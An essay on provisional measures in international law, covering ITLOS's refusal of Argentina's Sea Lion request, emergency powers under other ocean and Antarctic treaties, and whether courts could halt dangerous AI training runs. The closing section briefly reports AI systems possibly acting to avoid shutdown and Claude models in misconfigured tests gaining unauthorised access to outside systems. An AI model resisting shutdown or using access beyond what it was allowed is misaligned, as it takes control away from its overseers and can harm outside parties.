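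To order provisional measures against Myanmar, the ICJ had to find a right that Article 41 of its Statute could protect. It named two, The Gambia's right to seek Myanmar's compliance with the Genocide Convention and the right of the Rohingya to protection from genocide, and it assessed the danger by what might happen to the Rohingya. Judges could not easily apply this reasoning to the waste in the empty South Pacific, because fish and seawater hold no rights under UNCLOS, but the environmental ground would not require them to identify a threatened right.

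The ICJ returned to the subject in its climate opinion of 23 July 2025, which the UN General Assembly had requested on Vanuatu's initiative. The judges found unanimously that each state owes all others a duty to protect the climate system from greenhouse gases. They reasoned that every state has an interest in global commons such as the atmosphere and the high seas. They also kept the distinction in Article 48 between what injured and uninjured states can claim. The opinion is not binding and did not discuss provisional measures, but it makes it much harder to argue that the high seas concern only the states that use them.

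### A request on behalf of the high seas

Any party to UNCLOS could probably ask for an order to protect the high seas, even if it has not been injured itself. If only injured states could enforce Article 192 beyond national waters, often nobody could enforce it there. No party has yet asked for such an order without claiming rights of its own.

Judge Xue Hanqin, who dissented on standing in 2022, argued that a shared interest in the observance of a treaty does not by itself entitle every party to sue. Her objection is stronger for UNCLOS than for the Genocide Convention, because much of UNCLOS consists of bargains between particular states. If two neighbours dispute their sea boundary, a country on another continent has no grounds to sue either of them. But the duty to preserve the high seas is not a bargain of this kind, and a court can accept standing for that duty without accepting it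 for the whole treaty.

The applicant must also have a dispute with the other state. In Luxembourg's case against Mexico over a dredger, ITLOS had to consider whether a dispute existed on the date the proceedings began, according to the CML CMI Database. An uninjured state can meet this condition fairly easily by protesting to the other government and waiting for it to reject the protest.

Finding a respondent that a court can bind is harder. The United States has never joined UNCLOS, and it is now licensing companies to collect nodules from the international seabed. Mathlouthi argues that the duties to prevent pollution, take due care and assess environmental effects in advance bind it anyway as customary law, partly because of its own practice and its obligations under a 1958 treaty on the high seas. He points out that the sediment plume from the mining spreads beyond the licensed area.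 He may be right about the duties, but customary law does not give a court jurisdiction, so no state could take the United States to ITLOS or an Annex VII tribunal without its consent.

He suggests, among other steps, that the Authority's council request another advisory opinion. The recent agreement on biodiversity beyond national waters also gives ITLOS explicit advisory powers, as Völkerrechtsblog's *How ITLOS won the battle for advisory jurisdiction* notes. But Article 290 allows provisional measures only in a dispute, so judges cannot order them while preparing an advisory opinion. An opponent of the mining would do better to look for a respondent that has joined UNCLOS, such as the state whose flag the mining ship flies, because Article 209 requires flag states to regulate pollution from these ships. An order against that state might stop the ship, though its owner could then register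 it in another state.

Even parties to UNCLOS can keep some disputes out of court. Article 298 lets a state exclude disputes about military activities, and France has done so. If France resumed nuclear testing at Mururoa, an UNCLOS court would probably have no power to stop it, even if the fallout harmed the sea. Another treaty can also prevent a court from hearing a dispute. The tuna measures lapsed in 2000 because the arbitrators thought the 1993 fisheries treaty, which had its own rules on disputes, excluded compulsory proceedings under UNCLOS.

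The applicant need not always be a state. NORI, which obtained measures in ITLOS's seabed case of July 2026, is a company. It could apply because Article 187 of UNCLOS gives mining contractors access to the Seabed Disputes Chamber in disputes over their contracts. The treaty gives no such access to the people most likely to seek protection for the marine environment. An association of environmental lawyers and a group of war veterans asked a federal court in Argentina to block the Sea Lion oil project, according to Inside Climate News' *Lawsuit in Argentina Challenges British-Israeli Oil Project Near the Long-Disputed Falkland Islands*, but neither could have applied to ITLOS.

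A request to protect the high seas depends on a government willing to pay for a lawsuit and offend another government for a benefit it shares with everyone. When The Gambia sued Myanmar under the Genocide Convention, it had the backing of the 57-state Organisation of Islamic Cooperation. A state that sued over dumping in the South Pacific would probably want similar support, but an urgent request may not leave time to assemble it.

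### Argentina's request

Argentina had a stronger motive than the common good, because it regards the Falkland Islands, and therefore Sea Lion's oil, as its own. Sea Lion lies about 220 kilometres north of the islands, and its developers, Navitas Petroleum and Rockhopper Exploration, expect to produce the first oil in early 2028. Production should last 35 years, according to the Lowy Institute's *Sea Lion*.

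On 13 October 2026, Argentina asked ITLOS to order Britain to prevent the project's development and to grant no new permits on the disputed continental shelf, as MercoPress' *Argentina asks the law of the sea tribunal to halt Sea Lion* (2026) reported. Argentina made its requests more specific at the end of the hearing, and Britain asked the judges to reject them all, according to MercoPress' *Law of the sea tribunal to rule on November 28* (2026).

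Argentina based its case on four claims: that Britain was violating the coastal state's sovereign rights over the seabed, exploiting its resources unilaterally while the two countries were in dispute, failing to protect the marine environment, and aggravating the dispute. Argentina insisted that it was not asking the judges to decide who owned the islands, but Britain replied that this was the only issue in the case.

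Argentina had also asked the President of ITLOS, Maurice Kamga, to call urgently for restraint until the judges could rule. According to ITLOS's later order, he wrote to both governments on 28 October, calling on them to avoid anything that "might hinder" any order from having its effect. He used the same power that the President of the Seabed Disputes Chamber had used in NORI's case. That power does not require a finding on jurisdiction, so for the next month Argentina had more protection than the judges later gave it.

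Two members of ITLOS, Tomas Heidar and the Argentine Vice-President, Frida Armas Pfirter, withdrew from the case. Neither country then had a judge of its own nationality on the bench, so each chose one, as the rules allow. Argentina chose Raúl Vinuesa and Britain chose Vaughan Lowe.

Britain filed three witness statements but no written reply, and presented its arguments at the hearing on 10 and 11 November. Its Attorney General, Ellie Reeves, opened with the harm an unnecessary order would do, saying that any measures would interfere with Britain's affairs before a court had found that Britain had done wrong, or even that the court had jurisdiction (Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General's introductory remarks to the International Tribunal*, 2026). She said that the islanders risked losing billions of pounds in revenue and that the companies faced catastrophic losses. She then spent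 much of her speech on British sovereignty, including the 2013 referendum in which 99.8% of voters chose to stay British. This emphasis helped Britain's argument on jurisdiction because it made the case look more like a dispute over land.

### No jurisdiction on any of the four claims

Article 288 of UNCLOS limits the convention's courts to disputes about its interpretation or application. On 28 November, ITLOS held by 18 votes to 3 that a dispute does not qualify if it requires a decision on territorial sovereignty. It examined the four claims separately and found that the future arbitral tribunal would not have even prima facie jurisdiction over any of them.

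The claim about sovereign rights was the easiest to reject. To rule on it, the judges would have had to identify the coastal state, which they concluded would mean applying "not the Convention but other rules of international law" (quoted in MercoPress). They gave the same answer on unilateral exploitation. UNCLOS does restrict what neighbours may do while they settle a boundary, but Blaha (2026) points out in *ITLOS says no on Sea Lion* that ITLOS confined those rules to states whose maritime entitlements overlap. Argentina and Britain disagree about whose coast it is, whereas Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire each had an undisputed coast and disagreed about the line between their waters.

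On the claim about aggravation, ITLOS held that the duties to settle disputes peacefully and act in good faith, in Articles 279 and 300, cannot by themselves give a court jurisdiction. Otherwise a party to UNCLOS could bring any dispute with another party before the convention's courts by alleging bad faith.

ITLOS rejected the environmental claim, the one that might have survived, because deciding which country had to protect the marine environment around the islands "would necessarily entail a decision on sovereignty", according to Global Issues' *Tribunal rejects Argentina’s bid to halt oil drilling off Falkland Islands (Malvinas)* (2026). A court considers the environmental ground only after it has found prima facie jurisdiction, so the judges never asked whether a spill was likely, how much damage it would do or how soon it might happen.

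Eighteen judges voted to refuse, a large majority at a stage where applicants usually succeed. Blaha, a fisheries adviser who had followed the case, had expected Argentina to pass the test. Perfil's *Brasil y Chile votaron contra la Argentina en el reclamo* (2026) lists the majority, which leaves Horinouchi, Patel and Vinuesa as the three who disagreed. The legal objection is a likelier explanation for the result than Perfil's, which is that the Brazilian and Chilean judges voted as they did because of their countries' relations with Argentina. That cannot explain a majority that also included judges from China, Ghana, Russia and Vietnam.

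### What Britain promised

ITLOS recorded Britain's statements that drilling would not begin before 21 March 2027, that no oil would be extracted before March 2028, and that "no further licenses will be granted as the licensing regime is suspended". Blaha thinks that in practice this looks much like the pause on new activity he had expected the judges to order, except that it depends on Britain's assurances.

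That overstates what Argentina gained. The companies already planned to start drilling in March 2027 and to produce oil in 2028, so Britain mostly promised that they would not start earlier than planned. The statement about licences describes an existing suspension, and Britain did not clearly undertake to maintain it. Argentina has no order to enforce and will receive no compliance reports.

Drilling will not start until late March. Blaha expects the arbitral tribunal to be in place by January, which would give Argentina some weeks to ask the arbitrators for measures before then. The March date also gave Britain a good argument that the request was not urgent, since the well could hardly damage the sea before the arbitrators could act. Argentina would therefore probably have failed to stop the drilling even if ITLOS had found jurisdiction, though it might have had a better case against new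 infrastructure or licences.

The order does not bind the arbitrators, who may find jurisdiction where ITLOS did not. In the tuna case, the arbitrators found no jurisdiction after ITLOS had found it. The Argentine government has said it will continue its legal and diplomatic action, according to Los Andes' *El Gobierno celebró que el Tribunal Internacional reconociera la disputa por Malvinas*.

### Whether it matters whose coast it is

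Bastión's *Malvinas*, a commentary published the day after the order, argues that Argentina lost because it based its case on articles that begin with the words "the coastal State", and the judges could not apply those articles without first deciding which state that was.

This explains why the claim about sovereign rights fails, but it applies less well to the duty to protect the sea. Article 192 applies to "States", wherever they are. Article 194 requires them to prevent pollution from activities "under their jurisdiction or control", and control is a question of fact. Britain governs the islands and decides who may drill, so Sea Lion is under its jurisdiction if the islands are British and under its control even if they are Argentine. Because Britain owes the duty in both cases, a court could examine whether it is taking enough care without deciding who owns the land.

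If parties to UNCLOS owe the duty to one another, Argentina can invoke it as a party, whether or not it owns the islands. The 2011 opinion does not quite establish this, because it concerned areas beyond national jurisdiction and Sea Lion lies within 200 nautical miles of the islands. But the shared interest does not obviously end at that limit, because oil and fish both cross it.

The best precedent is the 2016 award in the Philippines' case against China. The Philippines complained that Chinese fishermen were taking giant clams and endangered turtles from reefs in the South China Sea, and that China was destroying other reefs to build artificial islands. The arbitrators had no power to decide who owned the disputed reefs, and did not rule on it. They held that sovereignty was irrelevant to Part XII because the duties in that part apply everywhere at sea, and found that China had broken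 Articles 192 and 194. China took no part in the case and rejects the award. The Lowy Institute suggests that Argentina could reframe its claims along the same lines.

Global Issues reported that ITLOS called the treaty "applicable in the maritime areas in dispute" and told both countries it expected them to respect the treaty there. If the treaty applies there, somebody must be bound to protect those waters, and it is odd that a court cannot ask whether the state in control is doing so.

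There are good replies to this argument, the most important being that a duty owed to everyone does not give every court the power to enforce it. The ICJ said so in the *East Timor* case of 1995, when Portugal complained about Australia's treaty with Indonesia over the seabed off East Timor. The ICJ accepted that the right of peoples to self-determination was owed to all, but it declined to decide the case because it would first have had to judge the conduct of Indonesia, which had not consented to its jurisdiction. Argentina and Britain have consented to let UNCLOS courts decide disputes about the sea, but not about the islands.

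A court also has to look at the case the applicant has brought. Argentina described the dispute as being about Britain's "unilateral exploration and exploitation" of resources around the islands, based its case on its own sovereign rights, and asked for the whole project to stop. That remedy follows if Britain has no right to the oil, but a coastal state may drill for oil if it takes proper care. The lawsuit in the Argentine federal court has the same problem, because one of its complaints is that the developers have no environmental authorisation from Argentina. Only a court that considers the waters Argentine could regard that as a failure to protect the environment.

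Some environmental duties depend on ownership. Article 208 requires coastal states to regulate pollution from seabed activities within their jurisdiction. If the waters are Argentine, that task belongs to Argentina. A court could not decide whether British regulations were an acceptable substitute without taking a side on who owns the waters.

These replies justify the result for much of what Argentina asked, but not the idea that every environmental claim about disputed waters requires a ruling on sovereignty. If the judges meant that, they went too far. ITLOS had to decide only whether the treaty appeared to offer a basis for jurisdiction, and the 2016 award suggests that it did for a narrower claim about British care. Earlier arbitrators had also answered a similar question the other way. This weakens the argument that jurisdiction here was a question of law, which further evidence would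 not change, and that the judges therefore had no reason to leave it to the arbitrators.

ITLOS published declarations by Judges Brown and Marciniak and a separate opinion by Judge Infante Caffi alongside the order. Judges Adusu and Nguyen, who both voted with the majority, wrote a joint separate opinion. The Lowy Institute refers to this joint opinion in suggesting that some of the judges may have shown how Argentina could develop a case that avoids the question of territory.

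Samoa, unlike Argentina, claims nothing in the South Atlantic, so it would have no reason to mention sovereignty if it sued Britain over the risk of a blowout at Sea Lion. Article 297 of UNCLOS expressly allows claims that a coastal state has broken the treaty's environmental rules. Samoa would have to persuade the judges that Britain owes it a duty to protect the marine environment even inside national waters. If it succeeded, they would have to consider the wells, the equipment and the odds of a spill. Argentina is far closer to the oil, and it would be perverse if, because it claims the islands, it could not get a hearing that Samoa could.

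Argentina could ask for the same hearing by suing as an ordinary party to UNCLOS and reserving its position on sovereignty, but it would have to accept a smaller remedy. A court might order Britain to carry out a better assessment or keep well-capping equipment nearby, but it would stop the drilling only on strong evidence of danger to the sea. Even if Argentina won completely, Britain would still control the oil, which is what Argentina objects to most.

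## Similar powers in other treaties

The judges rejected Argentina's request without considering any danger to the sea, because a court can use Article 290 only in a case it can hear. States have since written similar powers into other treaties, sometimes with a lower threshold or without requiring a request. UNCLOS also lets the International Seabed Authority suspend mining without a lawsuit.

### Damage to fish stocks

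The 1995 Fish Stocks Agreement covers fish that move between national waters and the high seas or migrate across oceans, such as cod and tuna. Article 31 allows a court to order provisional measures to preserve the parties' rights or "to prevent damage to the stocks in question" (Centre for International Law, *1995 Fish Stocks Agreement*, 1995). ITLOS treated fish as part of the marine environment in the 1999 tuna case, a step that a court using Article 31 does not need to take. The agreement entered into force only in 2001, too late for that case.

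Article 31 also omits the word "serious". Read literally, it would let a court stop almost any fishing, since every catch removes fish from a stock. A more sensible reading would require damage to the stock's ability to replace itself. Suppose a stock has fallen to 12,000 tonnes of breeding adults, and a state plans to catch 300 tonnes a year while a case is pending. The catch might slow the stock's recovery without endangering it, so a court could find damage under Article 31 but not serious harm under Article 290.

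Article 31 also covers states that cannot agree on how to manage a shared stock. Under Article 7, any of them may ask a court for provisional measures to apply until they agree. These measures take the place of the missing agreement, whereas ordinary provisional measures protect the value of a future judgment.

The Fish Stocks Agreement uses the dispute rules of UNCLOS, so a party presumably still has to ask for measures. Those rules also apply to states, such as the United States, that have joined the agreement but not UNCLOS. Such a state may declare that ITLOS cannot order measures before the arbitrators sit unless the state agrees. Coastal states need not accept cases about how they manage the fish in their own 200-mile zones, so Article 31 of the agreement could matter mainly on the high seas. No court is known to have used the article.

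### Serious harm in Antarctica

The 1991 protocol on the Antarctic environment, in force since 1998, bans mining in Antarctica except for scientific research. It also requires states to assess planned activities and respond to environmental emergencies. Three arbitrators hear disputes about these duties unless both states have chosen the ICJ.

Under Article 6 of the arbitration rules in the Centre for International Law's *1991 Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991), the arbitrators may "indicate" measures to preserve the parties' rights "at the request of any party". They may also "prescribe" measures to prevent serious harm to the Antarctic environment and connected ecosystems, and the text does not mention a request for these. Article 6 requires the parties to comply promptly only with the environmental measures.

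The natural reading is that the arbitrators can impose binding measures to protect the environment on their own initiative, but can only recommend measures to protect a party's rights. The evidence is stronger on initiative, because the drafters required a request only for measures protecting a party's rights. The ICJ's later ruling that its own "indicated" measures are binding casts some doubt on the view that recommended measures are not. But if both kinds of measure were binding, the drafters would have had little reason to attach the duty to comply to only one of them.

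In the protocol, states gave a tribunal an environmental power that does not depend on the parties' rights. This only modestly supports reading Article 290 the same way, because states negotiated the protocol separately and adopted it nine years after UNCLOS.

The arbitrators can act on their own initiative only after someone has started a case. Normally a party must wait twelve months after asking for consultations before it can force the other into arbitration. In an emergency it can skip the wait, and the deadlines for appointing arbitrators are shortened to 14 days each. If the other side is uncooperative, forming the tribunal could still take six weeks, and the arbitrators then have two months to decide. The total is more than 100 days, compared with the 46 days ITLOS took over Sea Lion. Most work in Antarctica takes place in a summer season of about four months, so much of the damage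 could be done before the arbitrators issued an order.

If both states have chosen the ICJ, the environmental ground might not be available, because the ICJ would apply its own Statute. However, Article 6 seems to let a party ask the arbitrators for emergency measures first.

The arbitrators may not rule on territorial claims in Antarctica, where Argentina and Britain also claim overlapping areas. Unlike over Sea Lion, this would not block an environmental case, because the protocol binds its parties throughout the region, whoever claims the land. The protocol also lets any party with a "general or individual" legal interest join a case, reflecting the interest that states share in Antarctica. No state is known to have started an arbitration under the protocol.

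### Emergencies on the high seas

The 2023 agreement on biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction, in force since January 2026, protects marine life outside national waters. According to the text on EUR-Lex, Article 60 applies the dispute rules of UNCLOS, so courts can order provisional measures under Article 290 of UNCLOS to prevent serious harm to the marine environment. The same rules apply to states that join the agreement but not UNCLOS.

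Nishimoto (2023) traced the early drafts of these provisions to the Fish Stocks Agreement. The final text repeats that agreement's duty to seek practical arrangements while a dispute is pending, but it does not add a ground for provisional measures comparable to damage to stocks. The text helps an applicant mainly by creating more duties to sue over. For example, a state must examine any planned activity on the high seas that may have more than a minor or transitory effect, and assess it fully if it may cause significant harm.

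Article 24 also provides for emergency measures that don't require a court order. The Conference of the Parties, the meeting of all the states that have joined, must adopt them when a natural event or human-caused disaster has caused, or probably will cause, "serious or irreversible harm" to marine biodiversity. A state may propose measures, or the agreement's scientific body may recommend them. The conference can adopt them between meetings, but only if no other rule or organisation can deal with the harm in time. The measures expire after two years at most.

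This power applies only to disasters, and its purpose is to keep harm from getting worse. If a state licensed a company to dump waste in an uninhabited part of the South Pacific, the conference might have to wait until animals were dying to act, whereas a court could order measures under Article 290 before the first ship sailed.

The conference may also be slow. If it cannot reach consensus, it must confirm this by a two-thirds vote before it can decide by a three-quarters majority. Decisions normally take effect 120 days after the meeting that adopted them, and Article 24 makes no exception for emergencies. During that time a state can opt out on limited grounds, including that it cannot practicably comply. A state that opts out must take equivalent steps as far as practicable, but the state that licensed the dumping would choose those steps itself.

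The conference will meet for the first time on 11 January 2027, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *On a Matter or Involving It* (2026). A draft rule of procedure would require it to postpone a decision whenever it asks ITLOS whether a proposal is lawful. Postponement is reasonable for a permanent marine reserve, but ITLOS took 17 months to deliver its climate opinion, so the conference should exempt emergency measures from the rule.

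### Emergency orders from the Seabed Authority

Article 162 of UNCLOS allows the council of the International Seabed Authority to issue emergency orders, including orders to suspend or adjust operations, to prevent serious harm to the marine environment from seabed mining. The Authority's Legal and Technical Commission, a body of experts, can recommend an order to the council. Nobody has to bring a claim, prove a breach or show an injury. If the council's 36 member states don't reach consensus, an order needs a two-thirds majority, and a majority within any of the council's interest groups can block it. One of these groups represents states that invest in mining.

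The council is not known to have issued an emergency order. It has had few occasions to, because commercial mining under the Authority has not begun. Under Regulation 33 of the exploration rules, the Authority's Secretary-General has used a related power to take immediate temporary measures until the council can act. These last no longer than 90 days.

In November 2023, Greenpeace began protesting around a ship that was studying the after-effects of a mining test for NORI. Four activists climbed aboard. NORI complained on 25 November, and two days later the Secretary-General called on the protesters to stay 500 metres away and stop interfering, according to the International Seabed Authority's *The Secretary-General of the ISA takes immediate measures* (2023).

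According to the International Seabed Authority's *Interim Report on the Immediate Measures of the Secretary-General of the Authority* (2024), NORI's contract treated warnings to approaching ships as a safeguard against environmental damage, and Greenpeace had ignored such warnings. The Secretary-General relied on the precautionary approach and on a first impression of the facts, mostly from NORI's photographs and videos.

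A collision could have spilled fuel, so the concern had some basis. But the report does not estimate how likely a collision was or how much damage it would have done, and a court applying Article 290 would have wanted better evidence of serious harm. The report devotes far more attention to NORI's interrupted work, and the episode shows how easily an institution can use an environmental power to protect the activity it regulates.

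Greenpeace called the measures void and stayed until 4 December. A Dutch court ordered the activists off the ship but refused to impose the 500-metre distance, and the judge called the Secretary-General's version "not an enforceable measure", according to Greenpeace. The Authority conceded that its measures had been insufficient. The Secretary-General maintained in the International Seabed Authority's *Incidents in the NORI-D contract area of the Clarion Clipperton Zone* (2024) that the measures were not "orders", but that the regulations set no limit on their legal effect. This leaves it unclear what the measures were meant to require of Greenpeace.

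The Authority can control mining companies more easily than protesters, because the companies' contracts require them to obey the council's emergency orders. A company that mines only under an American licence has no such contract with the Authority.

### The mining companies' lawsuits

The American licences led to the first two lawsuits that the Seabed Disputes Chamber heard. In April 2025 the United States told its agencies to promote seabed mining under American law, including outside national waters (*Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026). TMC then announced that it would mine through an American subsidiary. According to Antsygina's *The Order That Changed More Than It Granted*, that subsidiary applied for areas that largely overlap with those the Authority had assigned to NORI and to Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd. (TOML), which TMC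 also owns.

In July 2025 the council asked the Legal and Technical Commission to look into contractors that might be breaking their obligations. All 21 contractors denied being at risk of doing so, but the commission questioned two of them further. It asked whether NORI was helping anyone to appropriate the seabed outside UNCLOS, and whether NORI had shared its exploration data. NORI and TOML sued on 5 June 2026.

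NORI asked the Chamber to halt the inquiry, stop the Authority from adopting or publishing any findings, and keep the inquiry from affecting the extension of NORI's contract. On 18 July the judges unanimously ordered much less, according to the ITLOS order. They ordered that NORI receive due process in both the inquiry and the extension, and enough information to answer the questions within a reasonable time. Both sides had to cooperate, avoid aggravating the dispute, and report by 31 August. TOML also won procedural protection but no suspension.

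The main legal obstacle was Article 189 of UNCLOS, which bars the Chamber from reviewing how the Authority uses its discretion, substituting its own discretion, or declaring the Authority's rules invalid. The Chamber may still decide whether the Authority has exceeded its powers, misused them, or applied its rules in a way that breaks a contract or the treaty. The Authority argued that it had discretion to decide whether to question a contractor. The judges answered that the legal framework required due process, so observing due process was "extraneous to the exercise by the Authority of its discretionary powers". They could therefore examine how the Authority ran its inquiry, but not whether it should suspect NORI.

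Antsygina considers this ruling on jurisdiction more important than the measures themselves because it gives every contractor a way to enforce fair procedure. The ruling is provisional, and the Chamber could reverse it when it decides the merits, though she thinks that unlikely.

The same distinction would probably apply to emergency orders. If the council suspended a mining test because the sediment cloud was spreading further than scientists had predicted, the contractor could hardly ask the Chamber to find that the sediment was harmless enough for the test to continue. But it could complain that the council had withheld the data, or had really acted to punish the contractor for its American plans.

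Acting quickly is the difficult part. A contractor could use the Chamber's reasoning about NORI's lost chance to be heard to challenge any order the council made without hearing from the contractor first. But the judges were not considering an emergency, and the power would be of little use if they required a long hearing before an order. Giving the contractor a day or two to respond, with a fuller review soon after the suspension, would protect both sides reasonably well.

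Article 189 also limits review of the Authority's failures to act. If the council did not stop a dangerous mine, the Chamber probably could not make that decision in its place. A state that wanted the mine stopped would do better to sue the state sponsoring the mining company and request measures under Article 290, because Article 189 limits only review of the Authority.

The council extended NORI's contract for five years shortly after the order. TOML's contract expires on 11 January 2027. In its *Statement on the Orders Delivered by the Seabed Disputes Chamber*, the International Seabed Authority said it would continue to carry out its mandate. Nothing in the orders prevents it from finding later that either company broke its obligations.

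| Power | What it protects | Who can start the process | Who decides | Threshold | Does the result bind? | Recorded use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNCLOS, Article 290 (environmental ground) | The marine environment | A party to a dispute | ICJ, ITLOS or arbitrators | Serious harm | Yes | Tuna (1999), Straits of Johor (2003), Ghana's oil fields (2015) |
| Fish Stocks Agreement, Article 31 | Fish stocks that cross the limits of national waters or migrate widely | A party to a dispute | The same courts | Damage | Yes | None known |
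| Antarctic protocol, arbitration rules, Article 6 | The Antarctic environment and connected ecosystems | A party starts the case, and the arbitrators may then act without a request | Three arbitrators | Serious harm | Yes, though measures to preserve rights apparently do not | None known |
| Biodiversity agreement, Article 24 | Marine life outside national waters | A party or the scientific body | Conference of the Parties | Serious or irreversible harm from a disaster | Yes, except on parties that validly object | None before the first meeting in January 2027 |
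| UNCLOS, Article 162 | The marine environment, against harm from seabed mining | The council, usually on the commission's advice | The Seabed Authority's council | Serious harm | Yes, on contractors | None known |
| Seabed Authority's Regulation 33 | The marine environment, during exploration | The Secretary-General, after a report of an incident | The Secretary-General | Serious harm or a threat of it | Yes, on contractors; disputed for others | Greenpeace protest (2023) |

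## Whether the same reasoning supports restraining AI training

All the powers in the table protect nature, and most protect the sea. Many AI researchers believe that AI could also do irreversible harm to everyone, if developers build systems that people can no longer control. Developers produce new AI models through training runs, which are computations that last weeks or months. If a court may stop a state from dumping waste in an empty ocean while it decides whether the dumping is lawful, perhaps a court should also be able to stop a dangerous training run.

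The argument from analogy has six premises:

1. A court may protect an interest that all states share before it decides a case.
2. Some training runs endanger such an interest, much as dumping endangers the sea.
3. The state where the run takes place has a binding duty that the run would breach.
4. A court has jurisdiction over that state.
5. The evidence of danger is good enough for an interim order.
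6. A halt would reduce the danger instead of moving it elsewhere.

A court could stop a training run only if all six were true, and no international court has the necessary jurisdiction over the United States or China, whose companies train the most capable models. The argument therefore doesn't show that a court could stop a run now. The rest of the argument still matters because states could agree to give a court jurisdiction, and they would first want to know whether an order would make sense.

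### Powers that courts already have

Article 290 of UNCLOS shows that states can let a court protect a shared interest before judgment, but the only such interest it covers is the marine environment. UNCLOS does not mention AI, and judges cannot extend a treaty power to a new subject just because the reasons for it apply there too. At the ICJ, provisional measures under Article 41 of the Statute protect only the parties' rights.

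The ICJ partly avoided this limit in The Gambia's case by treating compliance with a duty owed to all parties as a right of each of them. The European Union's court went further in 2017, when it ordered Poland to stop most logging in the Białowieża Forest until the court ruled on a complaint by the European Commission. The Commission was defending EU law on protected habitats and had suffered no loss itself. Courts can therefore protect shared interests before a final ruling, but only if a treaty allows it.

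The reasons for provisional measures apply to AI at least as strongly as to the sea. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, finds that scholars and institutions have given too little attention to compensation and liability for AI harms that cross borders. Legislators could require compensation for ordinary losses, such as those of a foreign bank ruined by a faulty trading program. But such laws would not help after a catastrophe that left nobody to pay or receive compensation.

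### The high seas and a data centre

Unlike the high seas, which nobody owns, a data centre stands on one state's territory. This difference looks important because states have long guarded their freedom to decide what happens on their own land.

But the law on preventing harm is concerned with where the harm occurs. UNCLOS applied to the MOX plant's discharges even though the plant stood on British soil. The Institut de Droit International (2023), a learned society of international lawyers, describes the duty to prevent environmental harm as covering both other states and areas beyond national jurisdiction. In its climate opinion, the ICJ held that the customary duty is "not confined to instances of direct cross-border harm", as Völkerrechtsblog notes. For example, emissions from a coal-fired power station warm every country, not only the one where it stands.

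Sayapin (2026), in *International Law for a Fragile World*, compares technological risks with ecological ones. Both can cross borders, accumulate and become irreversible, but AI systems can also act autonomously. An AI system might, for example, take steps to avoid being shut down.

The analogy is weaker in another respect. The sea needed its own ground because fish have no government to act for them, but nearly everyone whom an AI system might kill lives in a state that could ask for an order to protect its people, as Australia did against nuclear fallout in 1973. If a training run endangered everyone, every state could rely on the rights ground.

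A common-interest ground would therefore add less for AI than it does for the marine environment. In 1973 the ICJ protected only the applicants' territory, not the ocean. A court could hardly keep an escaped AI system out of New Zealand alone, so an order that protected one country would protect the others too. A separate ground would help mainly when the applicant could not show that it was itself in danger. If AI systems began disabling power grids, for example, a small island state with few computers might be the last to suffer. A court limited to the rights ground might then find that the state's rights were safe for now.

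Training an AI model can lead to harm even before the model is released, because companies first test new models and use them in their own work. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, judges in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its systems are less likely to cause catastrophic harm through customers' use than through use inside the company. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), also by Anthropic, describes four misconfigured tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems.

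Most training runs, such as one that produces a better weather forecast, endanger nobody, so an applicant would have to identify a particular run or type of run as dangerous. The benefits of training are also more widely shared than those of dumping waste, which saves one company money. A new model might help to find a drug that people everywhere could use, so delaying it might harm them too. That is a reason for a court to keep any halt short, but the danger is still just as widely shared.

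Governments increasingly agree about AI's worst dangers. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) cites risk frameworks from China and the United Arab Emirates, and laws in Brazil and South Korea, as evidence that views are converging. This supports the claim that the danger is shared, but it does not show that any of these governments would let a court act on it.

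### What the host state owes to others

A state may not knowingly let people use its territory to injure other states. In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission tried to spell out how this rule applies to hazardous activities. Article 3 of its articles on prevention requires the state where the activity takes place to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm abroad or at least minimise the risk. UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* describes this as an obligation to make best efforts, like the one ITLOS found for greenhouse gases.

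Parts of the 2001 text suit AI well. Article 2 defines risk to include a low probability of disastrous harm. Under Article 11, if a state has not notified the countries at risk, they can demand consultations and ask it to suspend the activity for a reasonable period where appropriate. But the articles are not a treaty, and Article 1 limits them to harm from an activity's physical consequences, such as flooding or radiation. A model that breaks into foreign hospitals' computers does its damage through data, so a court would have to decide whether any resulting deaths count as physical consequences of training the model.

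If the customary duty covers AI, it binds the United States and China even if they sign no treaty. Similarly, the University of Auckland says that customary law on climate will continue to bind the United States after it leaves the Paris Agreement. But it is hard to establish what custom requires for a new technology.

Cyber operations are the closest existing example, and they are not encouraging for an applicant. According to the Lieber Institute's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Cyber Operations*, there is apparently no consensus on how due diligence applies to them. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential study of international law in cyberspace, recognises a more limited duty than the one in environmental law. A state must act only if it knows about the operation and the harm meets a high threshold, and it need not monitor its networks or take preventive steps. If the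 same rule governed AI, a state could avoid responsibility by never investigating what its companies were training.

Others think the law requires more. Just Security describes an arguable duty on states to take care when they allow the development of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that states are already obliged to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. They rely on the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law, and on the right to life in human rights law. Their argument does not depend on scientists agreeing on the probability of extinction. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

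A court might not accept either precaution or the right to life as a basis for restraining AI training. ITLOS avoided ruling on the status of precaution in 1999, and in 2011 its Seabed Disputes Chamber saw only a trend towards making the precautionary approach part of customary law. China has signed but never ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main treaty on the right to life, and the United States has long denied that the covenant protects people outside American territory.

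A narrower argument is more persuasive. ITLOS based the level of care states must take over greenhouse gas emissions on the probability and severity of the harm. By that standard, a state could hardly claim to be making its best efforts if it required nobody to assess the most powerful training runs while the developers themselves published warnings of catastrophe. An applicant could plausibly allege that such a state had breached its duty to prevent harm.

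The host state would then be at fault for failing to supervise the training run. The state could correct this by requiring tests and inspections while the run continued, so the breach would not automatically justify a halt. To obtain a halt, the applicant would have to argue that no supervision could make the run acceptably safe. Existing law offers some support for that argument but no clear rule. The International Law Commission took up due diligence as a general topic in 2025, and UNIDIR notes that the special rapporteur acknowledged a lack of clarity in his first report, in April 2026.

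### The Council of Europe's convention

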